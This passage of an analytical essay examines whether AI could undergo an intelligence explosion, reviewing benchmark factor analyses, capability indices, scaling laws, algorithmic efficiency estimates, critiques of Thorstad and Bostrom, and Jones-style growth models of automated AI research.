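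Benchmark scores may also correlate because newer models are better at everything, just as shoe size correlates with reading ability among schoolchildren because both increase with age. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested this explanation on 96 model configurations, each with scores on all 12 benchmarks. The largest of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared. After Zhu adjusted the scores for release date, its share fell to 59.6%, though the sample was too small to be sure that it had fallen at all. Newer models really are better, so this adjustment may also remove real differences in ability. Still, a factor that partly tracks release date is weaker evidence of a single underlying ability.

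Zhu also predicted each model's scores on four benchmarks of paid professional or multi-step work from its scores on the other tests. A model's average score explained 77% of the variation, and three separate factors explained 81%. Using several factors gave no advantage with another family of prediction methods, but those methods fitted the data worse overall. A single number therefore captures most of the differences between these models, but probably not quite all of them.

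Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, suggests that the general factor is getting weaker. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, it accounted for 90% of the variation, or 77% after he removed the trend over time. In typical human studies, it accounts for 40–60%. On four benchmarks, the factor's share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer links the decline to models that specialise in step-by-step reasoning. That would fit Chilson and Schwitzgebel's picture of strange intelligence, but the later group contains only four models, and he calls his results provisional.

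He also reports that after removing the general factor, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks became negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as evidence of specialisation beneath the general factor. I think the negative correlations are mostly an arithmetic result of removing the factor. The five benchmarks have almost equal weight in it, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average. The five remainders must then add up to about zero, so some must be negative when others are positive. If they vary equally, their average correlation has to be about −0.25, whatever the models are like.

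Even with a perfect general factor, we couldn't say how many times more intelligent one model is than another. Krakauer converts his factor into a score from 0 to 100, with Meta's Llama 2 70B Chat at 0 because it was the weakest model in the sample. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo scores 14, GPT-4 scores 58 and GPT-4o scores 86. Llama 2 could certainly do some tasks despite its score of 0. Including a weaker model in the sample would have raised all four scores, so we can't conclude that GPT-4 is four times as intelligent as GPT-3.5-Turbo because its score is about four times as high.

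The correlations also come from models that companies built with similar methods and overlapping data, often with these benchmarks in mind. They mildly support Chalmers's hope that useful abilities will improve together, but they are much weaker evidence about machines designed by other machines, which might be very different.

### Two current yardsticks

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. As *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains, Epoch estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, then fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

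GPT-5's score is 15% higher than Claude's. If Epoch had given the two models 30 and 50 points instead, the gap would still be 20 points but GPT-5's score would be 67% higher, so neither percentage is meaningful. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) describes its own capability scale, which is also built from benchmark scores, as having "an arbitrary origin and unit". A similar index in *FrontierCS 2* (2026) puts Kimi K2.7 at zero, though Kimi plainly has some ability. Ten more points on that index raise the odds of success roughly 2.7-fold, so it works much like an Elo rating.

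The Epoch index is still good for ranking models. *Messier* (2026) used a different collection of test results to rank 74 models, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.84 with Epoch's. The index can also show that one gap is larger than another, if we accept the statistical model behind it, but it can't show that intelligence has doubled.

METR's *time horizon* has a more meaningful unit, the time a skilled person takes to do a task. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) contrasts METR's approach, which ties a model's ability to something people can interpret, with Epoch's, which gives that up to combine more benchmarks.

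A time horizon can meaningfully double, since a four-hour task takes twice as long as a two-hour task. But that doesn't make the system twice as intelligent, any more than finishing a marathon makes a runner four times as fit as someone who can manage ten kilometres. The same progress can also look linear on one measure and exponential on another, as it would if the Epoch index rose by the same number of points each year while the time horizon doubled each year.

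Ord compares the time horizon to the number of tasks per failure. METR's longest tasks take people about 16 hours, so its current tests can't measure horizons beyond that. Even with an endless supply of longer tasks, an infinite time horizon would only mean that a system never failed at the kinds of computer work in the test. It might still learn slowly from new examples or lack creativity, and another system might solve much harder problems with far less computing power. Ord adds that a time horizon measures duration, not speed, so a rise to infinity wouldn't by itself shorten the generation time that singular growth depends on. He is right about the scale, but a machine that could do software work of any length without failing would still be alarming.

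We can measure how much AI speeds up its own development using only a ranking of machines by ability. Suppose researchers with AI assistants reach a certain level of machine ability in six months, and researchers without them would have taken a year. The assistants have doubled the pace, whatever number we assign to that level. We could therefore rate a machine by the year in which unaided people would have built its equal, and call it an explosion if a machine they wouldn't have built until 2100 appeared in 2035. But nobody can observe what unaided people would have done, so forecasters have to extrapolate it from earlier progress, which requires choosing a scale.

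## How much ability does extra computation buy?

Intelligence has no agreed unit, but computing power does, so several writers have used computing power as a stand-in for intelligence. They estimated how many operations the human brain carries out per second and then calculated when computers would catch up.

In the late 1990s, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer would need about a billion operations per second to detect edges and movement as well as the nerve cells of the retina do. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 trillion (10¹⁴) operations per second. Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book gave 10¹⁶ for reproducing what the brain does and 10¹⁹ for simulating one particular brain in detail. The most careful review came in 2020 from Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy.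 He thought 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at less than 10%.

If computing power doubles every two years, it takes 13 years to get from Moravec's figure to Kurzweil's lower one, and 40 years to get from 10¹⁵ to 10²¹.

Supercomputers passed 10¹⁴ operations per second in 2005 and 10¹⁶ in 2011, and since 2022 a single AI chip has been able to do about 10¹⁵ simple operations per second. Reaching these speeds did not by itself make any of these machines intelligent. The estimates concern how fast a computer must be to run the right program, and Carlsmith warned that the right program might be very hard to create.

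Developers now use computation to find a program as well as to run it, so perhaps training should be compared with all the computation a brain does while it learns. A thirty-year-old has lived for about 950 million seconds. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, that makes about 10²⁴ operations. Figures in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* imply that OpenAI used about ten times as many to train GPT-4. Using as much computation as a brain doesn't guarantee the same abilities, since GPT-4 knew far more facts than any thirty-year-old but was much worse at many things thirty-year-olds find easy.

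### Scaling laws

Training the same kind of model at several sizes is a better way to find out how much extra computing improves it. The usual measure of a language model's error is its *loss*, which is high when the model predicts the next piece of text badly. A *scaling law* is a formula that relates the loss to the resources used in training. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss was roughly proportional to the amount of computing raised to the power −0.05.

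By this formula, ten times the computing multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. The next tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by about 11% again. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰ times the computing, or about a million times as much.

The exponent varies between studies, and small differences matter a great deal:

| Exponent | Error left after ten times the computing | Computing needed to halve the error |
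|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 89% | about 1,000,000 times |
| −0.093 | 81% | about 1,700 times |
| −0.154 | 70% | about 90 times |

The middle exponent comes from small models that Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), and the last comes from a 2022 study they cite. Their own exponent isn't strictly comparable with Kaplan's because it excludes the error that even the best possible model would make in predicting the next word.

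Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, relate computing to ability more directly than studies of loss do, since a model's loss doesn't show whether it can debug a program. They developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index and applied it to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. On their original scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60, GPT-4.5 2.09 and GPT-5 2.65. They also looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, where the models within each family share algorithms and data, and fitted a straight line between the models' scores and the logarithm of their training computing. On average, ten times the computing added about 0.4 points, a little over a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Estimates for the individual families ranged from 0.3 to 0.5.

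GPT-4.5 provides a check on this. According to *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, OpenAI used about ten times as much computing for GPT-4.5's main training as for GPT-4's, and GPT-4.5's benchmark results were at least as good as expected from the trend in Llama 3 models. The 0.49-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 also fits. But the two models were nearly two years apart, and at the rate Ho and colleagues estimate, better algorithms alone should have added more than half a point in that time. OpenAI evidently got a below-average return on the computing, the algorithms or both.

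### Training and answering

A company trains a model once but pays for more computing every time the model answers a question. This difference has become important since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced *reasoning models*, which work through many intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI's charts for the first of them, o1, showed its accuracy on a mathematics competition rising by roughly equal amounts each time the computing grew by the same factor. This held for both the computing used to train the model to reason and the computing it used to answer.

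In December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 on a set of visual puzzles. The model solved 75.7% of them. With 172 times as much computing per puzzle it solved 87.5%, so its failures fell by about half. Most of the extra computing went on repeated attempts, with 1,024 per puzzle instead of six. This is closer to adding processing capacity than to adding intelligence, although it did produce correct answers that six attempts had missed.

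Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They add that answers from reasoning models cost substantially more. Suppose a reasoning model saves $180 million in training but costs one cent more per answer. The extra cost cancels the saving after 18 billion answers, which isn't many for a popular chatbot. Extra thinking also limits how many automated researchers a company can run. If each researcher uses ten times as much computing to think, the same chips can run only a tenth as many.

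### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Until 2025, each new GPT model took more computing to train than the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5, though the better model, very likely took less than GPT-4.5. GPT-5 came out six months after GPT-4.5 and scored 0.56 points higher on the scale used by Ho and colleagues, about as much as the best models usually gain in a year.

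Epoch's explanation is *post-training*, the later stage in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for good answers. Most developers had been using about a hundred times as much computing for pretraining as for post-training. Reasoning methods then made tripling the computing for post-training at least as useful as tripling it for pretraining. In Epoch's illustration, a company that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training.

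OpenAI could presumably have built an even better model by giving GPT-4.5 the same treatment. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the problems to train it on and the computing power for the necessary experiments, while competitors were gaining on it. Josh You, an Epoch analyst, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, which was "a big disaster" from OpenAI's point of view.

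These figures cover only the final training run, so they don't show that OpenAI got more ability for less computing overall. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments, rather than to final training runs or answering users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more computing in total.

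The computation used in final training runs explains little of the progress after GPT-4. Epoch AI notes that most of the leading models released in the next two and a half years, including o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training computation. At the average rate for Llama models, tripling training computation adds less than 0.2 points, but o3 scored 0.9 points higher than GPT-4. Roughly four-fifths of the gain must have come from elsewhere, such as better algorithms, better data and longer thinking.

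Epoch expected the savings from post-training to be temporary. Developers were increasing post-training computation as much as tenfold every four months, so it would soon make up a large share of the total, and tripling it would then raise the total substantially.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

Researchers usually measure gains in algorithmic efficiency by how much less computing it takes each year to train a model of a given ability. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is a sixfold fall per year, but their range runs from no fall to fiftyfold. The estimate depends on how much ability a tenfold increase in computing adds, because the less it adds, the more of the past progress must have come from algorithms. That amount differs among the three model families, and most of the uncertainty comes from the Llama models. A second method, which follows the models with the best algorithms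 instead of the most capable models, gives a ninefold fall, with a range of three to forty.

Forecasters who take the low end of these ranges will expect progress on a fixed stock of chips to stop, while those who take the high end will expect the same chips to do in a year what would otherwise take fifty times as many chips.

Gundlach and colleagues, in a paper revised in 2026, question whether a single rate exists. A widely cited 2024 estimate, also led by Anson Ho, put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. To see where that gain came from, Gundlach's team trained small models with and without the period's main innovations, and found less than a tenfold improvement. Adding published estimates for the innovations they hadn't tested still brought the total to less than a hundredfold. The innovations also overlapped. Multiplying their separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement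 over the oldest design, but combining them gave only 7.9-fold.

Their explanation is that some of the most important innovations help large models much more than small ones. The biggest was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced the LSTM. Transformers needed about an eighth of the computing that LSTMs did to reach a modest level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a more demanding one. Extrapolating to the computing that a typical notable model used in 2023 gives early transformers a 352-fold efficiency advantage. A better balance between model size and data, along with a few smaller changes, brings the total gain to 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold per year. Innovations whose benefits grow with scale account for 88% of this gain, measured logarithmically.

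The measured rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on the baseline algorithm. If a company trains ever larger transformers of one modern type, their advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% per year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at about twofold. The same models show rapid progress against LSTMs and none against ordinary transformers, although nobody has invented anything new since the first of them.

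The extrapolation goes far beyond the experiments, in which the largest transformer had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), tiny by current standards. Nobody has tuned LSTMs as thoroughly as transformers, and the study stops in 2023, before reasoning models. But if the extrapolation is even roughly right, it counts against an explosion that relies on better algorithms alone. Automated researchers with few chips would have to test their ideas on small models, where the best ideas might look unimpressive or even harmful. They could avoid this only by predicting which ideas would work at scale, and human researchers haven't been very good at that.

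### Thorstad's case

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. But he thinks it unlikely that their intelligence would then grow as an intelligence explosion requires, exponentially or faster and for long enough to exceed ours by orders of magnitude.

He begins by arguing that such growth would be extraordinary, so the claim that it will happen needs extraordinary evidence, and showing that it's physically possible isn't enough. Plenty of things grow quickly for a while and then stop. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to historical human population figures and found that the population would become infinite in 2026, but it is actually a little over eight billion.

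Readers of *Summary*, an Effective Altruism Forum digest of the paper, objected to the demand for *sustained* growth. One saw no need for more than a few days of explosive growth. That seems right, but those few days would have to contain an enormous amount of growth, and Thorstad doubts there would be that much.

He also argues that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Computer chips kept improving at the pace of Moore's law between 1971 and 2014, but this took 18 times as much research effort at the end of that period as at the start. Artificial researchers would also be left with the ideas that are harder to find.

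The chip example is less discouraging than it looks. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times in those years, so an 18-fold increase in research effort means each doubling took only about 14% more research than the last. If each doubling of computing power also doubled the amount of research that machines could do, the extra difficulty would hardly slow them down. Thorstad therefore has to rely on his other arguments to show that the loop would stop.

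One argument is that a process with several parts can run no faster than its slowest part allows. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's work can be sped up without limit and the rest can't be sped up at all, the whole becomes at most ten times as fast. Better chips require mines, factories and power stations, and it would be surprising if all of these became thousands of times more efficient overnight. This is a strong argument against very fast explosions. However, he concludes that one bottleneck would be enough to "halt" an explosion, while his example shows only that it would limit the speed, and many people would still be alarmed if AI research went ten times as fast as it does now.

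Physical limits are the next obstacle. Transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if they draw too much power, and new factories cost billions of dollars. Another reader of *Summary* suspected that the point about power was mistaken, because energy use has not grown faster than computation. Limits on transistors have also mattered less than one might expect, because AI companies can buy more chips. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the computing used to train notable models has grown about fourfold per year, which is more than a millionfold in a decade, compared with 32-fold under Moore's law. This growth is also limited, mostly by money and electricity.

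Ord also expects growth to level off, though possibly at a very high level. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists several ceilings that machines might hit long before the limits of intelligence itself. The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best possible computer, and the best neural network may be far worse than the best program. Training data may lack information that nobody has written down. Even a machine that used its resources perfectly would be limited to the resources of one star for a very long time.

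The last of the five arguments bears most directly on whether processing capacity can stand in for intelligence. Thorstad cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. In every case, exponential growth in computing brought at best linear gains in performance. He also points out that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. He asks anyone who believes this to explain what "intelligent" means here, and why more of it would make a machine better at designing machines.

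He also finds Chalmers's example of Turing unconvincing. Turing worked at the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so his success gives no reason to expect the same returns after many generations of improvement. And some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was, yet they didn't design a computer.

### Bostrom's recalcitrance

Bostrom makes a more detailed case for rapid growth in *Superintelligence*. He divides the design effort that goes into improving a system, which he calls *optimization power*, by the system's *recalcitrance*, the effort it takes to raise its intelligence by one unit:

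rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Suppose the machine does its own design work, and a machine that is twice as intelligent supplies twice the effort. If recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance halves each time intelligence doubles, the machine improves four times as fast after each doubling. Each doubling then takes half as long as the last, and intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time.

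Bostrom gives several reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Engineers could quickly tidy up the first brain emulation, feed a machine the contents of the Library of Congress, or give it more hardware. Thorstad accepts that these would help but sees no reason to think they would help enough, since humanity already has the Library of Congress. Bostrom also suggests that a single clever insight might be all that is missing, or that a machine might suddenly improve once its general reasoning became good enough to work on itself. Thorstad argues that these suggestions just restate the hope that an explosion will happen.

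Bostrom supposes that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months with roughly constant effort, about in line with Moore's law and improvements in software. Going from 200 to 400 units of capacity then takes about as much effort as going from 100 to 200, so each unit takes about half the effort. Thorstad replies that the historical effort rose 18-fold and that chip capacity isn't the same as intelligence.

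The reply about effort is weaker than he thinks. The 18-fold increase is in the effort per *doubling*, while Bostrom's definition concerns the effort per *unit*. The number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold over the same period, so the research needed for each additional transistor still fell enormously. If intelligence and design effort both grew in proportion to transistor counts, Bostrom's equation would still produce an explosion. The other reply is much stronger, because there is no historical evidence that they grow in that proportion. But the historical record doesn't rule out an explosion either. Ord warns in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that returns over a limited period can't show whether growth will eventually explode.

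### Linear on which scale?

Whether performance has risen "only linearly" depends on the measure. The chess and Go results are Elo ratings, and a linear rise in Elo means exponential growth in playing strength.

Thorstad anticipates this kind of reply and invites defenders to name a plausible measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially. He says nobody has named one. The year after his paper came out, METR introduced such a measure, the time horizon. Ho and colleagues found that their own scores for models, which rise roughly linearly over time, explain 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the models' time horizons. The same progress is therefore roughly linear when measured by their scores and exponential when measured by time horizon.

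Their formulas also suggest that using ten times as much computation for training adds about 0.4 points, which makes the time horizon about four times as long. This estimate is rough because it combines averages from different sets of models, and it could easily be off by a factor of two. But if it is about right, time horizons grow less than proportionally to computation, as Thorstad would expect.

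He wrongly infers from this that if intelligence grows sublinearly with computing, exponential growth in intelligence would need computing to grow faster than exponentially. Suppose intelligence were the square root of computing, which is a sublinear relationship. If computing quadrupled every two years, intelligence would double every two years, which is still exponential growth. His conclusion follows only if intelligence grows as slowly as the logarithm of computing, and whether it does depends on the scale used to measure intelligence.

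The example of the 33-million-fold growth in transistor counts has the same weakness. If ability means the inverse of Kaplan's loss, 33 million times as much computation makes a model 2.4 times as good. If it means the time horizon, the model becomes about 45,000 times as good by the formulas above. Neither extrapolation is credible, and the growth in transistor counts gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

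This doesn't help defenders of the explosion much. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), the computer scientist Toby Walsh used the same point against them. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) also quotes his complaint, which applies whatever the scale, that people confuse the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve one's intelligence at it. A longer time horizon in programming shows a gain in the first, but it might bring little of the second.

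Some evidence suggests that progress has sped up, even on a scale where it looks linear. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.35 points per year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. Their method isn't very reliable, since it also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none. If the acceleration is real, reasoning models are the likely cause, and human researchers could have produced it without any self-improving loop.

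### More labour without more intelligence

A commenter on *Summary* thinks Thorstad addresses the wrong argument, and that the strongest argument for an explosion is about the price of research rather than intelligence. If investment in AI makes a year of researcher-equivalent work cheap enough quickly enough, the amount of research could grow faster than the problems get harder. There might then be "orders of magnitude more effective intellectual labour from AI than from humans", even if no machine were orders of magnitude more intelligent than a person.

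This reply avoids most of the argument about scales, because counting finished experiments or working programs doesn't require a unit of intelligence. It also fits the chip example, in which each doubling took only 14% more research than the last. Ord's labour explosion is the same idea, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats it as a rough lower bound, since the machines could also use their time to become more intelligent.

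Thorstad could accept nearly all of this. He explicitly separates the hypothesis he attacks from weaker economic claims, which he calls highly contentious but worth serious consideration. But he can't treat the failure of the stronger hypothesis as a reason to expect an uneventful century.

Bottlenecks are still a problem for the labour argument, though. Drug research productivity per dollar fell more than fortyfold between the 1950s and the 2000s. In theory, a thousandfold increase in the work of chemists and biologists would make up for that 25 times over. But much of the money pays for clinical trials, and the extra work would not make patients recover any faster.

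## Do current models of AI-driven AI research describe growth in intelligence?

Most current models of an intelligence explosion borrow their main equation from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 to explain how new ideas make economies grow. In his equation, the speed of technological progress depends on the number of researchers and on the technology they already have:

Ȧ = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

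*A* is the level of technology, and Ȧ is the rate at which it rises. *L* is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each one is.

The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the rate of progress, but some of them will work on the same idea or get in each other's way. If λ is 0.8, doubling their number multiplies the rate of progress by about 1.74, and if λ is 0.6, by about 1.52.

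The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were 0, a fixed number of researchers could improve technology by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.6, that percentage falls by about a third each time the level of technology doubles, and if β is 0.8, it falls by more than two-fifths. With either value, progress slows unless the number of researchers keeps growing.

Artificial researchers can supply that growth. In the version that Ord sets out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, *A* stands for AI's algorithmic efficiency, and *C* for the computing power available to run it. The amount of AI labour is then L = C × A. A company whose chips can run 1,000 artificial researchers can run 2,000 once each of them needs half as much computing. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

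Ȧ = δ × (CA)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If the stock of chips is fixed, everything in front of the last *A* is constant, and the outcome depends on the exponent 1+λ−β. Growth is exponential if the exponent is 1 and slower than exponential if it is below 1. If the exponent is above 1, which happens whenever λ is larger than β, growth accelerates towards infinity at a finite date.

Suppose λ is 0.8 and β is 0.6, so that the exponent is 1.2. When efficiency doubles, the company has twice as many researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 1.74. Ideas have also become harder to find, which multiplies it by 0.66. The net effect is that growth is 15% faster after each doubling. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.8, the exponent is 0.8, and the same calculation makes growth 13% slower after each doubling. Here is what happens if efficiency starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of 50% a year:

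| Years | Exponent 1.2 | Exponent 1 | Exponent 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 32 | 12 | 7.6 |
| 9 | 100,000 | 90 | 25 |
| 10 | infinite | 148 | 32 |
| 20 | – | 22,000 | 243 |

The three cases are indistinguishable after one year, but by year ten one of them has reached a vertical asymptote. Growth becomes infinite only if each gain helps with the next one immediately. Real generation times would prevent that, but a 100,000-fold gain in nine years would still be dramatic.

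### More work or better work?

No researcher becomes more intelligent in this derivation, so Ord calls the result a labour explosion. He thinks economists chose efficiency because it lets them avoid the awkward problem of measuring intelligence.

He is right to treat it as a rough lower bound if the rest of the model is right. But L = CA assumes that AI can already do all of the research as well as people can, and that only labour is scarce. If either assumption is false, the outcome could easily fall below that bound.

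The model also assumes that enough copies of a mediocre researcher can replace an excellent one. Tadepalli finds this implausible for AI research, because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. This is the same problem as in the case of the clerks and the fraudulent supplier.

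Tadepalli's own model divides research into many tasks, all of them necessary. *Capability* is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all, and gains in efficiency help only with those tasks. If only efficiency improves, people still have to do the remaining tasks, which holds up the rest of the research. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks and do less of each. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough, and extra progress in one can't make up for too little in the other.

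Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon to estimate how fast capability is growing. If AI can do every research task up to a certain length, the work left for people is the share of research that consists of longer tasks. The central estimate is that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. If people still had to do half of all research, one doubling would reduce their share to 20% and the next to 8%.

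In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires each doubling of research effort to more than double efficiency. Each doubling of effort must also more than double capability, which is the amount of research that people could support if AI labour were unlimited. Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 doublings for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, so both conditions hold, but the first only just. In 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from plausible ranges, both held 49% of the time. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are too uncertain to estimate that probability.

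This model is closer to Good's argument, because a system with a longer time horizon can do things that no number of its predecessors could. But it measures capability only up to the human level. Above that level, where Good's argument begins, the model no longer separates quality from quantity. A machine that chose research directions better than any human would count only as more efficient at that task, as if it were a larger number of ordinary researchers. Tadepalli acknowledges that this leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement.

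Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, include a separate variable for AI's capabilities, which depend on both algorithms and the computing used for training. They admit that nobody understands the returns to intelligence very well, so in one formula they convert capability into extra computing for running the AI. Using estimates from an earlier study, they calculate that one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index is worth as much as running the old model with 16–35% more computing.

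GPT-5 scores 20 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At that exchange rate, a company without GPT-5 could do the same amount of research by running Claude with 20 to 400 times as much computing power. That may be reasonable for research that both models can do, but the exchange rate doesn't apply to a problem that Claude would never solve with any amount of computing power.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe an economic version of Chalmers's correlation obstacle. They separate the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy, and the feedback loop requires only the narrow ones. Efficiency could therefore explode while AI improved much more slowly at work that is harder to check, as Ord also suspects.

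Even the explosion in efficiency might be short. If AI can improve only some of the processes in training a model, the rest will limit the gain, as in Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks. And if the low-level code that runs on the chips already achieves 50% of the maximum possible speed, even a brilliant programmer can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt" and think such spurts are likely.

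### Estimating the returns to research

Nobody can observe λ and β directly, but their ratio is easier to estimate. In Jones's equation, technology grows at a steady percentage rate only if the benefit of extra researchers exactly offsets the growing difficulty of research. λ/β then equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. If the number of researchers doubles every year and efficiency doubles every six months, the ratio is 2.

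*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses this method and calls the ratio *r*. It compares how quickly software has improved in several fields with how quickly research effort has grown, and estimates that *r* is between 1 and 4. If *r* is above 1, full automation of AI research would make progress accelerate. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) builds on these estimates to model the initial speed-up and how far software could improve before reaching its limits.

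Ord, however, uses *r* for the exponent 1+λ−β. In the first example above, *r* is 1.33 by Eth and Davidson's definition and 1.2 by Ord's. In the second, the values are 0.75 and 0.8, respectively. Both definitions put the threshold at 1, so they give the same answer about whether progress accelerates, but using a value from one definition in the other's equation gives the wrong date for the asymptote.

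The ratio alone doesn't determine the date either. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.3, the ratio is still 1.33, but the exponent is only 1.1. With the same initial growth rate of 50%, the asymptote is at 20 years instead of 10.

Tadepalli lists estimates of the ratio from several studies. Besides the papers already mentioned, they include one on language models and computer vision by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, and one on computer chess by Ege Erdil and colleagues.

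| Estimate | Evidence | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | several fields of software | not given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | mostly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

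Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include values both above and below it. Much of the uncertainty is about how fast efficiency is improving. Tadepalli estimates that research staff grows about 2.4-fold a year and efficiency about 2.5-fold, which gives the ratio of 1.07. If algorithmic efficiency grew sixfold a year, which is Ho and colleagues' central estimate, the same staff growth would give a ratio of 2.1. If we counted only the improvements that work equally well at every scale, which Tadepalli estimates at about 9% a year from Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the ratio would be 0.1.

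In Tadepalli's simulations, learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

The estimates based on staff numbers are probably too high if the stock of chips is fixed. While AI companies were hiring, they were also buying far more computing power, and some of the past progress came from experiments this made possible. Crediting all of that progress to the staff exaggerates what extra researchers could achieve without more computing power.

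Chan and colleagues calculate that if the ratio stayed at Ho and Whitfill's central values after AI took over all the research, and there were no other bottlenecks, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half. This assumes that the ratio, estimated while companies grew to a few thousand researchers, still applies to millions.

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this is implausible, because extra researchers help only if somebody can divide the work into useful pieces and combine the results. With a constant λ of 0.8, a thousandfold increase in researchers makes progress about 250 times as fast. If the work could be divided among only ten times as many researchers, progress would be 6.3 times as fast, and the other 99% of the researchers would have nothing useful to do. The essay still forecasts that automated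 research will eventually produce a technological explosion.

### Better chips and more chips

Under the formula L = C × A, AI labour can grow through a rise in either *C* or *A*. In a *software explosion*, AI improves its own algorithms, which raises *A* on a fixed stock of chips. In a *chip-design explosion*, AI designs better chips, which raises *C* because each chip does more operations per second. In a *chip-production explosion*, AI and robots build more chip factories and power stations, which raises *C* because there are more chips. The chip-design and chip-production explosions are both growth in processing capacity.

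Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because a company can use better software almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. The software explosion is therefore the fastest kind, but also the most likely to run out of chips.

Even modest growth in computing power can make a large difference. In the example where λ is 0.6 and β is 0.8, growth gradually slows. If computing power also grew by 26% with each doubling of efficiency, the benefit of the extra researchers would cancel the growing difficulty, and growth would be exponential. If computing power grew any faster, growth would accelerate. If it doubled whenever efficiency did, the exponent would be 1.4, and the asymptote would come after five years.

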